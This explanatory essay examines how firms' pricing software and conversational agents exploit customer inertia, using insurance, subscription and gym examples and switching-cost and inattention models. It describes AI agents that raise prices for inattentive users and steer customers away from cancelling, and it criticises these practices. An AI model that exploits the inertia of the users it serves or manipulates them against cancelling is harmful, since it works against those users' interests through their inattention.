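# When agents serving firms learn to exploit the inertia of their own users

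## Firms' agents, their users and the meaning of inertia

Firms increasingly let software decide what each customer pays, which offers they see and how to answer their complaints. The software learns from records of earlier customers, including who stayed after a price rise. In a simple home insurance example, Ann and Ben own identical houses and use the same insurer, which expects each of them to cost it £300 next year in claims and expenses. Ann has renewed six times without complaint. Ben phoned last year to complain about an increase and got it partly reduced. This year the company quotes Ann £420 and Ben £350. The pricing software charged Ann more, without any employee choosing to, because a model predicted that she would not look elsewhere.

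Ann and Ben are fictional, but the pricing method is real. *General insurance pricing practices* (2019), a study of home and motor insurance by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), breaks a typical price into expected claims, the firm's costs and a margin. Only one firm in the sample used the same margin for all its business. An August 2015 bulletin from Rhode Island's insurance regulator, reproduced by the Casualty Actuarial Society, describes one way of setting prices person by person. The insurer looks at how a policyholder reacted to earlier increases and works out how large an increase that person will tolerate before comparing prices elsewhere.

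### How a firm's agent sets a price

The company's pricing software is an example of a firm's agent, meaning software that chooses prices, offers, recommendations or replies for a firm in dealings with its customers. Those customers are the agent's users, whether or not they know it is there. Many of these systems are less sophisticated than the word "agent" suggests. An insurer's agent may be a regression fitted to old renewal records and a program that searches for the most profitable prices. The most sophisticated agents are language models that hold conversations with users, including users who have come to cancel. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* explains that this supplier of such agents charges its clients for results, which can include "a saved cancellation" or an upsell. Charging for saved cancellations gives the supplier a reason to build an agent that is good at preventing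 cancellations, though it doesn't mean that the supplier trains a model to do so.

Simple or elaborate, a firm's agent has a policy and an objective. The policy is the rule, often a learned one, that maps what the firm knows about a user to an action such as a price or a message. Economists would say "strategy", as Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) note in *Learning to Charge More*, a theoretical study of pricing algorithms. The objective is the quantity that the system's makers train it or tell it to make as large as possible. If the objective is profit on a single renewal, that quantity is

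expected profit = r(p, x) × (p − c)

where p is the price, c is the cost of serving the user, x is what the firm knows about the user, and r(p, x) is the retention probability, the chance that this user stays at this price. Suppose that the insurer's model produces the following estimates for its two customers, each of whom costs £300 to serve.

| | Chance of renewing at £350 | Chance of renewing at £420 | Expected profit at £350 | Expected profit at £420 |
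|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 95% | 93% | £47.50 | £111.60 |
| Ben | 90% | 30% | £45.00 | £36.00 |

The software picks the more profitable price in each row, so Ann pays £70 more than Ben. The formula has no term for loyalty. The gap comes entirely from r, which falls by two percentage points for Ann and by sixty for Ben for the same price increase.

Profit is only one possible objective. According to the FCA, some insurers maximise the number of customers or the share who renew. The pricing staff at Brazilian motor insurers whom Perrone and Valiati (2025) interviewed for *Drivers of Switching in Autoinsurance* aim for a retention probability within a target range. Such objectives would not necessarily help Ann. An insurer that wants to keep as many customers as possible while earning a fixed total profit would still raise her price before Ben's, because it loses fewer customers for each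 extra pound it earns that way.

Restricting the policy helps her more. The NAIC's *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015), written by a task force of US state insurance regulators, distinguishes the pricing of individual policies from "ratebook" optimisation, in which software adjusts the factors for whole classes of customers. According to actuaries cited by the task force, two people with the same risk profile pay the same under ratebook optimisation. An agent restricted to this method cannot distinguish Ann from Ben, although it could still raise the price for a class of people who seldom switch.

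### Three reasons for staying

Ann's six renewals fit three different explanations. She may like her insurer and think the policy is worth the money. She may know of a cheaper one and have decided that the saving isn't worth the forms and phone calls. Or she may leave the renewal letter unopened every year while the direct debit goes through.

In the second story she stays because of a switching cost, which is the money, time or trouble it takes a user who has thought about changing supplier to do so. In the third she stays through inattention, which means that she doesn't consider whether to stay, so the default continues. Both produce inertia, which is staying with a product or supplier, for whatever reason, when a better choice is available, leaving aside the trouble of moving. If Ann's policy is the best one for her, she is not inert in this sense. Economists use the term in different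 ways. *Dynamic Consumer Demand at Large Scale* (2026) comes close to this meaning when it describes consumers who repeat a choice even when switching would be optimal, whereas Perrone and Valiati use "choice inertia" for any strong influence of the last choice on the next one, including brand loyalty.

A firm can seldom tell the three stories apart from its own records. The NAIC task force quotes Towers Watson, a supplier of pricing software, as telling customers that its demand models estimate how likely a policyholder is to renew and do not describe who shops around. In a 2025 GlobalData survey of British consumers, reported by Life Insurance International, 24.6% of respondents had renewed their motor insurance without shopping around, and another 44.3% had shopped around and stayed. An insurer that sees only its own renewals records both groups the same way.

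Longer purchase histories do not settle why people repeat their choices either. *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (2026) uses 47,933 soft-drink purchases by 8,100 American households. The households largely stuck to their choices, which could mean that buying a drink makes people likelier to buy it again, or that they have always preferred it. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*, argue that researchers must rule out such rival explanations before they use an estimate of inertia to predict the effect of new prices. In their own data, repeat buying was consistent with loyalty but not with search or learning.

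Researchers cannot separate the reasons customers stay with a firm from renewal records alone. Perrone and Valiati could see the offers each driver had turned down, because Brazilian motor policies do not renew automatically and a broker collects quotes from several insurers each year. The previous insurer's offer was on average cheaper than the others, so many drivers who would have looked inert were taking a good price. An analysis that ignored the rival offers overstated inertia.

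*Salience and Switching* (Kiss, 2014) studies a Hungarian publicity campaign that reminded some drivers that they could change insurer. The campaign raised switching by 12 percentage points from a base of 20%. A reminder does little to reduce the paperwork of switching, so inattention must explain a good part of why drivers had stayed with their insurers.

The most striking test comes from Medicare Part D, the American prescription drug insurance programme, in which private companies offer the plans. In *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2023) studied low-income members whose default changed when their plan's price bid rose just above the government subsidy. Members who did nothing stayed in their plan if its bid was just below the subsidy, but were moved to a randomly chosen plan if it was just above. The share who switched plans rose from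 close to 0% below the subsidy to 97% above it. Members who had seemed attached to their plans would not pay even $2 a month to keep them.

How a price rise affects a user depends on why they stay. If Ann likes her insurer, an extra £70 costs her £70, but she still has the policy she prefers. If she stays because of a switching cost equivalent to £100, her loss is limited, because she will leave once a rival is more than £100 cheaper. Inattention sets no such limit, because a user who isn't thinking about switching doesn't weigh the loss.

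Brot-Goldberg and colleagues could check this because how well each new plan covered a member's existing drugs was random. Members assigned one of the worst-fitting plans cut their drug consumption by 12.6%, compared with 4.3% for those with better coverage. Yet members with the worst-fitting plans were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to make an active choice than those with the best-fitting ones. A switching cost of ordinary size cannot easily explain such a small response.

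These were poor people in a heavily subsidised scheme, and users who pay the bill themselves may react more. In *Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D*, Heiss, McFadden and colleagues (2019) found that members without the low-income subsidy were more likely to pay attention when their own plan got worse, for instance through a higher premium. The onset of a chronic illness requiring costly drugs had no such effect, although it can make a different plan much better value. Their model treats paying attention and choosing a plan as separate steps. It assumes that only past events can prompt members to pay attention, and that the future costs of rival plans affect only those who do. They found that inattention was an important source of inertia and that switching costs also contributed.

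None of this need enter the insurer's calculation. If r is high, the formula gives Ann a high price whichever story is true.

### When worse treatment is exploitation

A firm exploits inertia when it treats a user worse because the user will not respond, rather than because they cost more to serve. The worse treatment may be a higher price, a poorer recommendation, a discount that only other people hear about, or a reply that steers the user away from cancelling. Ann's quote would not be exploitation if her house were more likely to flood and the extra £70 covered the extra claims. The NAIC task force recommends a similar cost test for insurance, under which customers with the same risk profile should pay the same premium for the same cover, apart from temporary differences while an insurer phases in new rates.

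This definition is based on why the firm's agent treats a user as it does. It leaves out the user's reason for staying, which the agent usually cannot see. It therefore covers some users who like the product and would knowingly pay more for it. "Exploitation" is a strong word for these cases, where the harm is mildest. The definition also does not require anyone at the firm to intend the result. Whether the firm does wrong is a separate question, because the agent acts for the firm and the user cannot count on the duty of loyalty that a solicitor owes a client.

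Chica and colleagues show that pricing algorithms can also learn to keep prices high when they compete with each other, but that harm requires rivals, whereas a firm can exploit its own customers' inertia without any. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites German petrol markets in which margins rose 28% where two local competitors both adopted pricing software, while prices did not change where a seller had no local competitor.

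### The case for charging inert users more

Defenders of Ann's quote see it as ordinary commerce. Cinemas charge students less than other adults, and telephone companies make introductory offers to new customers. Byrne and McCarthy (2020), economists at the Central Bank of Ireland, point out in *Differential Pricing* that such differences can bring in people whom a single price would shut out. The NAIC task force also acknowledges that insurers had long adjusted their rates by judgement, considering how many policyholders an increase would drive away. Models have quantified that judgement and allowed insurers to apply it to much smaller groups.

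The cinema comparison fits some users better than others. An adult who pays full price at the box office has seen the price and decided that the film is worth it. If Ann is inattentive, she has made no such decision about paying £420, so her payment is poor evidence that the policy is worth that much to her. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2024) describes a starker case, in which people keep paying for subscriptions they no longer value.

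A better argument for the practice is that a firm that expects to profit from customers later will compete harder to sign them up now. Heidhues, Johnen and Rauber (2020) set this out in *Economic Research on Loyalty Price Discrimination*, a survey for Britain's competition authority. In the simplest model, competition forces firms to hand back all of the later profit as a lower first price, which economists call a complete waterbed effect. Ann may have had a cheap first year, in which case the £70 gap overstates what she has lost. A ban on the gap could also backfire. If a firm must offer everyone the same price, every cut it makes to attract newcomers also costs it revenue from people who would have stayed anyway, so it cuts less.

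The argument is sound as far as it goes, and it means that the difference between two quotes doesn't directly measure the harm. But Heidhues and colleagues expect the waterbed effect to be incomplete in practice for many reasons, and the FCA found that many British insurers kept raising margins after they had recovered the initial discount. The discounts also don't always go to the people who fund them. Someone who changes insurer every year gets an introductory price each time and never pays the later increases.

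Consumer groups in the United States say that the people left paying are disproportionately poor. The surveys that the NAIC task force collected disagree on whether poorer people shop around less. In an insurance industry poll, 68% of people with incomes under $35,000 had compared prices when they last bought car insurance, against 61% of those above $100,000. A separate study found that 21% of households with incomes below $20,000 had shopped for car insurance in the past twelve months, against 26% of those with $100,000 or more.

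## Switching costs and prices based on purchase history

Economists usually use two-period models to work out how far a cheap first year makes up for a higher price later. Customers choose a supplier in the first period and decide whether to stay in the second. Most of these models leave out inattention. They assume that customers consider every offer and stay because they like the product or face switching costs. Any harm in such a model would therefore occur even if Ann read every renewal letter.

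### A two-period example

Suppose several insurers sell the same policy, and each spends £100 a year to serve a customer. Changing insurer takes a customer time and trouble worth £20. Each customer buys cover for two years, and a pound next year is worth as much as a pound now. Insurers can charge old and new customers different prices, but they cannot commit in the first year to a price for the second.

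The second year is easier to work out, so it comes first. A rival has no later profit to look forward to, so competition brings its offer down to £100. An existing customer who switches would pay that £100 and go through £20 worth of trouble, so her current insurer can charge her £120 (strictly, a penny less) without losing her, and earn £20. She is a locked-in user, meaning one whose switching cost is high enough that the firm can worsen the deal without losing her.

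In the first year, every insurer knows that a customer who signs now will bring in £20 in profit next year. An insurer that charged £90 would lose £10 now and gain £20 later, so a competitor could profitably take its newcomers by charging £89. The undercutting stops at £80, where this year's loss cancels next year's profit. The customer pays £80 and then £120, which together equal the cost of two years' cover. This is the complete waterbed effect from the previous section. Farrell and Klemperer (2007) call the pattern "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing in *Coordination and Lock-In*, their survey of the field. The pattern is the same whether or not customers look ahead, because all the insurers will charge £120 in the second year and both kinds of customer therefore pick the lowest first-year price.

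Now suppose that half of the customers can switch at no cost, and that insurers cannot tell who they are at the start. In the second year, an insurer that charges £120 loses the customers who can switch freely and earns £20 on each of the others. It would earn nothing by matching its rivals' price of £100. A new customer therefore brings an average of £10 in later profit, so competition lowers the first-year price only to £90.

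| | First year | Second year | Total paid | Cost of cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked-in user | £90 | £120 | £210 | £200 |
| Mobile user | £90 | £100 | £190 | £200 |

The insurers still break even. Over the two years, each locked-in user pays £10 more than her cover costs and each mobile user pays £10 less, so the locked-in half subsidises the mobile half. The locked-in user pays £20 more than the mobile user in the second year, but she loses only £10 overall because she had £10 off in her first year.

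The subsidy changes with the mix of customers. If nine in ten were mobile, a newcomer would be worth only £2 in later profit, and the first price would be £98. The few locked-in users would pay £218 in total, the worst result so far. When the firm can charge its old customers separately, the mobile customers in this example leave the others worse off, because they take the introductory discount without paying for it later. The common assumption that customers who shop around protect those who don't has some truth when a firm must charge everyone the same price.

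The outcome also depends on when the insurer learns which users are locked in. If its pricing software could identify them before they signed, competition would set their first price at £80 and mobile users' at £100, and everybody would pay £200 in total. But an insurer more often learns this from a customer's behaviour after she has joined, as Ann's did over six renewals, and by then no rival is bidding for her first policy.

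The example understates the harm from switching costs in one respect, because everyone buys exactly one policy a year whatever the price. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, describes a printer that is sold below cost but needs expensive ink. Buyers may choose a better printer than they need and then print too little. He adds that firms may compete away their later profits through wasteful marketing, which doesn't benefit the customers who eventually pay for it.

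### One price for old and new customers

Many firms cannot charge locked-in customers and newcomers different prices. A shop charges everyone the same for a carton of juice, and an industry's regulator may require a single price. Such a firm can harvest, which means setting a high price now to profit from its locked-in customers, or invest, which means setting a low price to win newcomers who will be locked in later.

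The balance depends on how many old customers the firm has. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 old customers, all willing to pay £120, but can attract new ones only by cutting its price to £100. The cut costs it £20 on each old customer, or £20,000 this year. Each new customer brings in no profit this year and £20 next year, so the cut pays only if it attracts more than 1,000 of them. An insurer with 100 old customers needs just over 100. Large firms therefore tend to set higher prices than small ones, which Klemperer calls the "fat-cat" effect. As a result, large market shares tend to shrink and small ones to grow, and an entrant that wants only new customers can undercut a large firm fairly safely.

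This can produce a loyalty penalty even though no firm treats its old customers differently from its new ones. Heidhues and colleagues point out that the penalty then appears between firms, with the large firm's long-standing customers paying more than the small firm's new ones.

*Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs* (Beggs and Klemperer, 1992) models two firms that compete indefinitely while new customers arrive and some old ones leave in every period. It finds that switching costs raise prices and profits, despite the firms' incentive to attract newcomers with low prices. Klemperer gives two reasons. A firm that lets its rival win today's newcomers will face a larger and less aggressive rival later, so it has less reason to compete for them. The newcomers also know that a firm that grows by cutting its price will later raise it, so they respond less to the cut.

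Software that prices each customer separately means the firm no longer has to choose between harvesting existing customers and investing in new ones. The insurer can charge Ann a high price while offering a newcomer a low one. The newcomer's low price doesn't reduce what the insurer earns on Ann's policy, because she doesn't receive it.

### Why theory disagrees about average prices

Economists still dispute whether switching costs raise average prices. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs can raise or lower prices but are more likely to raise them. In several later models, moderate switching costs lower them. Rhodes (2013) gives the clearest account of the disagreement in *Re-examining the Effects of Switching Costs*, using a model in which two firms each charge a single price to overlapping generations of buyers. Each buyer is in the market for two periods, first "young"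 and then "old", and her taste for the two products changes at random in between.

Four forces act on the price in this model. Firms want to charge more to old buyers who are reluctant to leave, and less to attract the other firm's old buyers. They also want to charge less to young buyers, who will be valuable later. But young buyers are wary of a low price that may not last, so they respond less to price cuts, which pushes prices up. When two firms share the market equally, each has as many old customers to exploit as it has to win from its rival, so the two forces involving old buyers cancel out and the net effect on price depends on the young buyers.

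When a young buyer later gets stuck with a firm, the firm earns the full price of another sale, while she loses only the difference between its price and its rival's. The firm's gain is much larger than her loss, at least when the switching cost is moderate, so firms' eagerness to attract young buyers outweighs those buyers' wariness of getting stuck. Rhodes finds that switching costs lower the long-run price unless buyers weight the future more than twice as heavily as firms do. With a switching cost equal to 70% of the price that would hold without one, the long-run price may be as much as 17% lower or 8% higher, depending on how patient each side is.

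Beggs and Klemperer reached a different answer because switching costs in their model are so high that customers never change supplier, whatever the price, so nothing offsets a firm's incentive to exploit its own customers. Rhodes's assumption that tastes change at random has the opposite effect. He finds that if people tend to go on liking the same product, the incentive to exploit old customers can win again. Rhodes also summarises a 2013 paper by Cabral that has a similar condition. In that paper, small switching costs make competition fiercer when firms can charge different customers different prices, provided that tastes do not persist too strongly.

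The few measurements fit the idea that the effect of switching costs on prices depends on their size. In a 2009 study that Rhodes cites, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi estimated that the psychological cost of changing brands lowered the prices of orange juice and margarine by 3–6%. Rhodes contrasts this with Viard's 2007 study of toll-free telephone numbers in the United States, where prices fell by 14% after switching became much easier because firms could take their number to a new supplier. Before that change, a company that had printed its number on every advertisement had far more to lose by switching than a margarine buyer does. Car insurance seems to lie between the two. Rhodes cites an estimate that changing insurer costs an American driver $116 on average, about 20% of a typical annual premium.

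But a lower average price would not necessarily help Ann. In Rhodes's model, old buyers always lose from switching costs, because even when the price falls, it never falls enough to make up for the harm. Some bear the switching cost, and others keep a product that no longer suits them. Young buyers usually gain, and over a lifetime the gain can outweigh the later loss because people prefer money sooner. If firms and buyers are equally patient, a small switching cost leaves a buyer better off over her lifetime as long as she values the second period at more than half of the first. Someone who joined before the discounts began, however, bears the loss without having had the earlier gain.

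Rhodes shows that, in some cases, switching costs raise the average price at first and lower it later. The period of higher prices may last for years. If one firm starts with most of the customers, as a former monopoly does, it tends to exploit them, so the average price paid starts high and falls as market shares even out.

### Poaching customers by their purchase history

A firm that records what its customers buy or do can use that history to set each customer's price, a practice called behaviour-based pricing. It can work even when there are no switching costs, because a past purchase reveals something about a person's tastes. Fudenberg and Tirole (2000) studied this case in *Customer Poaching and Brand Switching*.

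In a simple version of their model, two firms, A and B, are at opposite ends of a road of length 1, and customers are spread evenly along it. Distance represents taste, so a customer near A's end strongly prefers A. On top of the price, a customer at distance x from A bears a transport cost of tx if she buys from A and t(1 − x) if she buys from B, so t measures how much customers care about the difference between the products. Production costs nothing, and every customer buys one unit in each of two periods, with the same tastes in both.

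Consider first what happens if the firms keep no records. At prices a and b, the customer who is indifferent between the firms lives at

x = 1/2 + (b − a)/(2t)

and everyone to the left of her buys from A. Firm A's profit is a times x, which is greatest when a = (t + b)/2. Firm B faces the mirror image of this problem. The only prices that suit both are a = b = t, and the firms charge t in each period.

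Now let them keep records. The two halves of the road bought from different firms in the first period, so at the start of the second period A knows that its old customers live between 0 and 1/2. Let p be the price that A charges these people and q the price at which B tries to poach them. The indifferent customer among them lives at 1/2 + (q − p)/(2t). Firm A keeps those to the left of her, and B wins those between her and the middle of the road. The two profits are

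A's profit from its old customers = p × [1/2 + (q − p)/(2t)]

B's profit from poaching them = q × (p − q)/(2t)

Firm A does best with p = (t + q)/2, and B with q = p/2. Putting the second equation into the first gives p = 2t/3 and q = t/3. The indifferent customer is at 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. Everyone between 1/3 and 1/2 leaves A for B, which is a sixth of all customers. Another sixth leaves B for A, so a third of customers switch in total.

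Loyal customers pay twice as much as poached ones in the second period, which could fairly be called a loyalty penalty. But loyal customers still pay a third less than they would if neither firm kept purchase records. Firm B can offer A's customers a low price without offering it to its own, so it competes for customers it would otherwise have ignored, and A has to lower its price to keep them.

First-period prices move the other way. Fudenberg and Tirole show that they rise from t to t(1 + δ/3), where δ is the weight that people and firms put on the second period. People near the middle of the road expect to switch after the first period, so they care about later poaching offers. If A cuts its first price and wins more customers, B will make those customers a less generous offer later. The cut is therefore worth less to the people near the middle, so both firms have less reason to cut their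 first prices.

If t is £30 and both periods count equally, everyone pays £30 twice when there are no records. With records, the first price is £40. Loyal customers then pay £20, for a total of £60, the same as without records. Those who switch pay £10 in the second period, for a total of £50, but they get a product they like less, which on average offsets half of their £10 saving. The firms are the main losers, as their average takings per customer fall from £60 to about £56.70.

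Switching is pure waste in this model, because everyone started with the product they preferred. An earlier version of the paper by Fudenberg and Tirole therefore concludes that a ban on poaching discounts would maximize total welfare. But the firms would get the gain. Loyal customers would pay the same over the two periods as before, and those who would have switched would lose their discounts. Whether this applies to insurance, where Britain has banned price walking (raising the price a little at each renewal), depends on whether insurance customers behave like those in the model.

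There are reasons to doubt it. The loyal customers in this model stay with the product that suits them best, so they are not inert in the sense used here, and they all read the rival's offer. The model also assumes poaching is profitable. Fudenberg and Tirole report that about 20% of American households changed their long-distance telephone company in 1994, and that several companies paid people to switch in 1995 and 1996. But in March 1997 AT&T stopped offering new customers $100 because it found that people who took the money tended to switch back and forth between providers.

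### Paying customers to switch

In insurance, people mostly buy similar products and dislike the trouble of switching, so a model with switching costs may fit better. In *Paying Customers to Switch*, Chen (1997) assumes that two firms sell identical products. Customers are all alike when they first buy, and each then learns privately how much trouble it would be to switch.

Suppose again that cover costs £100 a year to provide, and that the trouble of switching is spread evenly across customers from £0 to £30. If the current insurer charges p and the other offers q, every customer whose trouble is less than p − q will leave. The equations are the same as those for the road, with profit margins in place of prices and £30 in place of t. The current insurer charges its old customers £120, its rival offers them £110, and a third of them switch.

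The first price depends on how much more a customer is worth to the firm that signs her than to its rival. That firm has a two-thirds chance of earning £20 in the second year, or £13.33 on average. Its rival has a one-third chance of earning £10 by poaching her, or £3.33 on average. Signing her is worth the £10 difference, so the firms compete the first price down to £90. Customers who stay pay £210 in total, while those who leave pay £200 and have up to £10 worth of trouble in switching.

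Cover for two years still costs only £200, so the waterbed effect is incomplete, even though nobody in the model is inattentive or mistaken. An insurer that signed nobody in the first year could still profit by poaching customers in the second, so it won't give up that profit to win new customers.

With a third insurer, two rivals would compete for each insurer's customers and bring the poaching price down to £100. The current insurer would do best to charge £115, and half of its customers would leave. Poaching would no longer be profitable, so firms would return all their later profit through a first price of £92.50. Customers who stay would pay £207.50 in total. They would still subsidise those who switch, but the insurers would no longer keep any of the money. *Supplier surfing* (Taylor, 2003) finds more generally that subscription markets with switching costs are fully competitive only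 when they have at least three firms. It also finds that, over more than two periods, firms even sell to switchers below cost and recover the loss from those who stay.

Prices rise over time in Chen's model because a customer's first purchase makes leaving harder, so firms set low prices to attract customers and charge them more later. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the first purchase only reveals a taste the customer already had, and prices fall as rivals use that information to compete. The British practice of offering a cheap first year and charging more at renewal looks more like Chen's model.

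In both models, firms would be better off if none of them could price on purchase history. Chen adds that customers do not necessarily gain what the firms lose, since some of it is lost to the trouble of switching. Firms still price this way because each may gain if it alone uses purchase histories, even though industry profits can fall once they all do, as Fudenberg and Villas-Boas (2005) note in their survey of this literature, *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Customer Recognition*.

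Their survey also describes a version of Taylor's model that resembles the treatment of Ann and Ben. Some customers tend to find switching easy and others hard. A firm takes a recent switch as a sign that the customer could leave again, so it charges her less than someone who stayed. Ben's complaint about last year's increase similarly suggested to his insurer that he might leave.

### When buyers see it coming

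A monopolist can lose money by using purchase histories to set prices if its customers foresee what it will do, even though it has no rivals that could use the histories to poach them. Hart and Tirole (1988), Villas-Boas (2004) and Acquisti and Varian (2005) all studied this problem, and Fudenberg and Villas-Boas set out a common version of it.

Imagine a news site with no competitors and 100 potential readers. The value they put on a year's subscription runs evenly from nothing to £100, and an extra reader costs the site nothing. If the site keeps no records, its most profitable price is £50. Half of the readers subscribe each year, and the site takes £5,000 over two years.

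Now suppose the site keeps records and its readers understand how it will use them. In the second year it can charge existing subscribers as much as the least keen of them will pay, and offer everyone else a lower price. If the least keen first-year subscriber values a year's subscription at £60, the site will charge her £60 in the second year and she will gain nothing that year. If she waits instead, she will be offered the second-year newcomer price of £30 and gain £30. She will subscribe in the first year only if that also gains her £30, so the site has to charge £30 that year. These prices are the best the site can do in the model, and they earn it £4,500 over the two years, a tenth less than it would earn without records.

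If readers look only at today's price, the result reverses. Nobody waits, so the site doesn't need to reward people for subscribing early. The first price in the same model is then about £57. The site later charges its old subscribers the same price again and offers £29 to the others.

| | First-year price | Second year, old subscribers | Second year, others | Site's revenue | Loyal reader pays in all |
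|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No records | £50 | £50 | £50 | £5,000 | £100 |
| Records, readers foresee their use | £30 | £60 | £30 | £4,500 | £90 |
| Records, readers do not foresee it | £57 | £57 | £29 | £5,714 | £114 |

Loyal readers' price rises in the second row and stays the same in the third, but they are £24 better off in the second. A regulator looking for price rises at renewal would therefore pick out the wrong site.

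Foresight matters more the longer the relationship lasts. Hart and Tirole's model has two kinds of buyer, say readers who value each year at £60 and readers who value it at £100. If a reader ever pays more than £60, the site learns that she is the keener kind and charges her £100 from then on. Paying more than £60 therefore gains her at most £40, once, while waiting until the price falls to £60 gains her £40 in every later year. If next year counts for more than half as much as this year and the relationship is long enough, she waits, and the site ends up charging everybody £60. Villas-Boas found that when new customers keep arriving, a monopolist that can also tell how long each person has been in the market does even worse, because it can't resist offering a very low price to those who waited.

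The monopolist cannot credibly promise to ignore what it learns. In all three papers, a monopolist that could make this promise would do best to charge everyone the ordinary monopoly price every year, at least when it and its buyers are equally patient. A firm might try to make the promise believable by keeping purchase histories out of its pricing software. That helps only if customers know about it, and most people have no way to check which records the software uses.

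### When history pricing hurts loyal users

These models suggest that pricing on purchase history hurts loyal users most when rivals cannot reach them or when they do not expect it. The customers on the road, who expected it and whom rivals could reach, paid no more over two periods than they would have without records. The news site's short-sighted readers, whom rivals could not reach, paid £14 more.

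A rival may fail to reach a loyal user for reasons that have little to do with her. Fudenberg and Tirole mention that some customers cost more to serve than others, and that the current supplier knows which. An insurer that tempts away another's customers may attract the ones with leaking roofs, while the old insurer matches its offer for the rest. A rival may also attract people who leave again as soon as another discount appears, as happened to AT&T. A paper by Jacques Crémer and co-authors models a long-established monopolist that faces a new entrant in every period. The monopolist's profits rise when more of its customers can switch cheaply, because these customers make it more expensive for an entrant to win the ones who are hard to move.

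Strong attachment can have a similar effect. In a 2004 model by Chen and Zhang, which Fudenberg and Villas-Boas describe, each firm has some customers who will never buy from its rival, and the rest have no preference. A firm that charges slightly more than its rival in the first period loses all the indifferent customers and so learns exactly which customers are captive to it. The rival, which sold to both kinds, learns much less. Both firms therefore have a reason to keep prices up, and on average prices are higher than they would be without purchase histories. Replacing the evenly spread tastes on the road with a captive group is enough to reverse the result.

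Foresight also protects people in competitive markets if a firm offers them a contract worth choosing. In the earlier example, half of the customers switch freely and locked-in users pay £210 over two years. If one insurer offers a two-year policy at £100 a year, locked-in users who know they will find it hard to leave take it, because it saves them £10. Mobile users still prefer to start at £90 and then switch. The insurers charging £90 now attract only people who leave before paying £120, so they lose £10 on each and must raise their first price to £100, which ends the subsidy to mobile users.

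Economists call users sophisticated if they foresee their own later inertia and how the firm will respond to it, and naive if they don't. The two-year policy depends on sophisticated users. A naive user who expects to switch easily next year compares £200 with £190 and turns the two-year policy down, then fails to switch and pays £210. Heidhues and colleagues make the same point about firms, which have a reason to promise low future prices only if customers would otherwise expect high ones. If customers don't expect high prices later, an honest insurer with a flat price looks expensive next to one with a cheap first year.

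Foresight does not help customers in every market. In Fudenberg and Tirole's road model, customers' expectation of poaching offers raised the first price from £30 to £40. Without that expectation, loyal customers would have paid £50 in total instead of £60. Foresight helps most when rivals are not competing for a customer, or when locked-in users can choose a contract that fixes later prices.

Ann may be worse off than any of these models predicts, because each assumes that she compares the renewal price with the alternatives and will leave if the gap is large enough. Heidhues and colleagues judge that switching and search costs alone usually cannot explain how much inertia people show. If Ann stays because she never considers leaving, she will not respond to a rival's offer, however generous, and she probably did not ask in her first year what the sixth would cost.

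## What inattention adds and how much it is worth

In the simplest model of inattention, a customer has a fixed probability, λ, of reconsidering each month whether her subscription is worth the price. Otherwise, she pays again by default. If she stops wanting the service today, she will make an average of (1 − λ)/λ unwanted payments before she cancels. That is one payment if her chance of reconsidering each month is one in two, and nine if it is one in ten.

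Unlike a switching cost, inattention sets no limit on the loss a user will put up with. She may cancel over a loss of £1 if she happens to think about it this month, or overlook a loss of £50 for a year.

### How inattention changes the renewal price

Suppose a gym sells two months of membership, and each month costs it £20 per member to provide. After the first month, each member learns how much a second would be worth to her, which is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to £100. The membership renews unless she cancels. If every member reconsiders, those who value the second month at the renewal price p or more will stay. The gym then earns an average of (1 − p/100) × (p − 20) from renewal per original member, which is highest when p is £60.

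Now suppose that each member has only a 60% chance of reconsidering, and that those who don't reconsider stay at any price. The retention probability becomes 1 − 0.6p/100, and the gym's most profitable price rises to about £93. At that price 44% of members renew, and nine in ten of those who renew have not reconsidered. If only half of the members reconsidered, the gym would do best to charge £100.

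The formula doesn't cap the price at £100. Above that, everyone who reconsiders leaves, and the gym earns more from the rest with every extra pound. The example follows a model in *Automatic-Renewal Contracts with Heterogeneous Consumer Inertia* (Johnen, 2018), which avoids this result by assuming that everyone notices a price no customer would willingly pay. If attention does depend on price in this way, a firm has a reason to keep each increase small enough to go unnoticed.

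So far the gym has set its renewal price after people joined. Johnen asks what happens when it has to commit to both prices at the start. The answer depends on what members believe about themselves. Let α be the real chance that a member reconsiders and a the chance she expects when she joins. A monopolist that knows both will charge a renewal price of

p = c + [(a − α)/α] × G(p)/g(p)

where c is the cost of the second month, G(p) is the share of members who value that month at less than p, and g(p) is the density of members who value it at exactly p. In the gym example, G(p)/g(p) is simply p.

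If members correctly believe they have a 60% chance of reconsidering, a equals α and the gym sets the renewal price at its cost of £20. Members are no more attentive than before, but they allow for likely unwanted payments when they join, so they will pay less for the first month if the second is expensive. If they believe the chance is 90%, the renewal price rises to £40. To get people to join at that renewal price, the gym has to charge £14.60 less for the first month than it would if renewal were £20, but it earns an average of £15.20 at renewal. It gains 60p per member, while the average member loses £1.80. The other £1.20 is lost because some members who value the second month at more than it costs the gym now cancel.

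Attentive customers can limit this kind of exploitation. Suppose half of the members always reconsider and the gym can't tell which ones. Those members take the cheap first month and often cancel before the expensive second one, so the gym does best to cut its renewal price to about £23. Mobile customers left locked-in users worse off in the previous section's two-period example, but the insurers there could not commit to a later price.

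Johnen finds that competition can remove this protection. Competing gyms can offer attentive people a contract priced at cost in both months. If attentive people prefer it to the exploitative contract, which has a low initial price and a high renewal price, gyms can sell the exploitative contract to overconfident people alone, and its renewal price returns to £40. In this example, attentive people would narrowly prefer the exploitative contract, because its discount is worth £15.20 to them and its higher renewal price costs them £14. They would choose the contract priced at cost if more people put a high value on the second month. Johnen cites evidence from American banking, where deregulation increased competition and banks responded by lowering the initial rates on adjustable mortgages and raising the later ones.

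In the model, reminders just before renewal also work better than warnings at sign-up. A warning can raise both members' real chance of reconsidering and the chance they expect. Overconfident members then choose contracts more as attentive members do, so the gym has less to lose from a high renewal price. If a warning raised both chances by five percentage points, the gym's £23 price would rise by about 70p. An unexpected reminder that raised only the real chance by five points would lower the price by about 85p.

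### Free trials and forgetting

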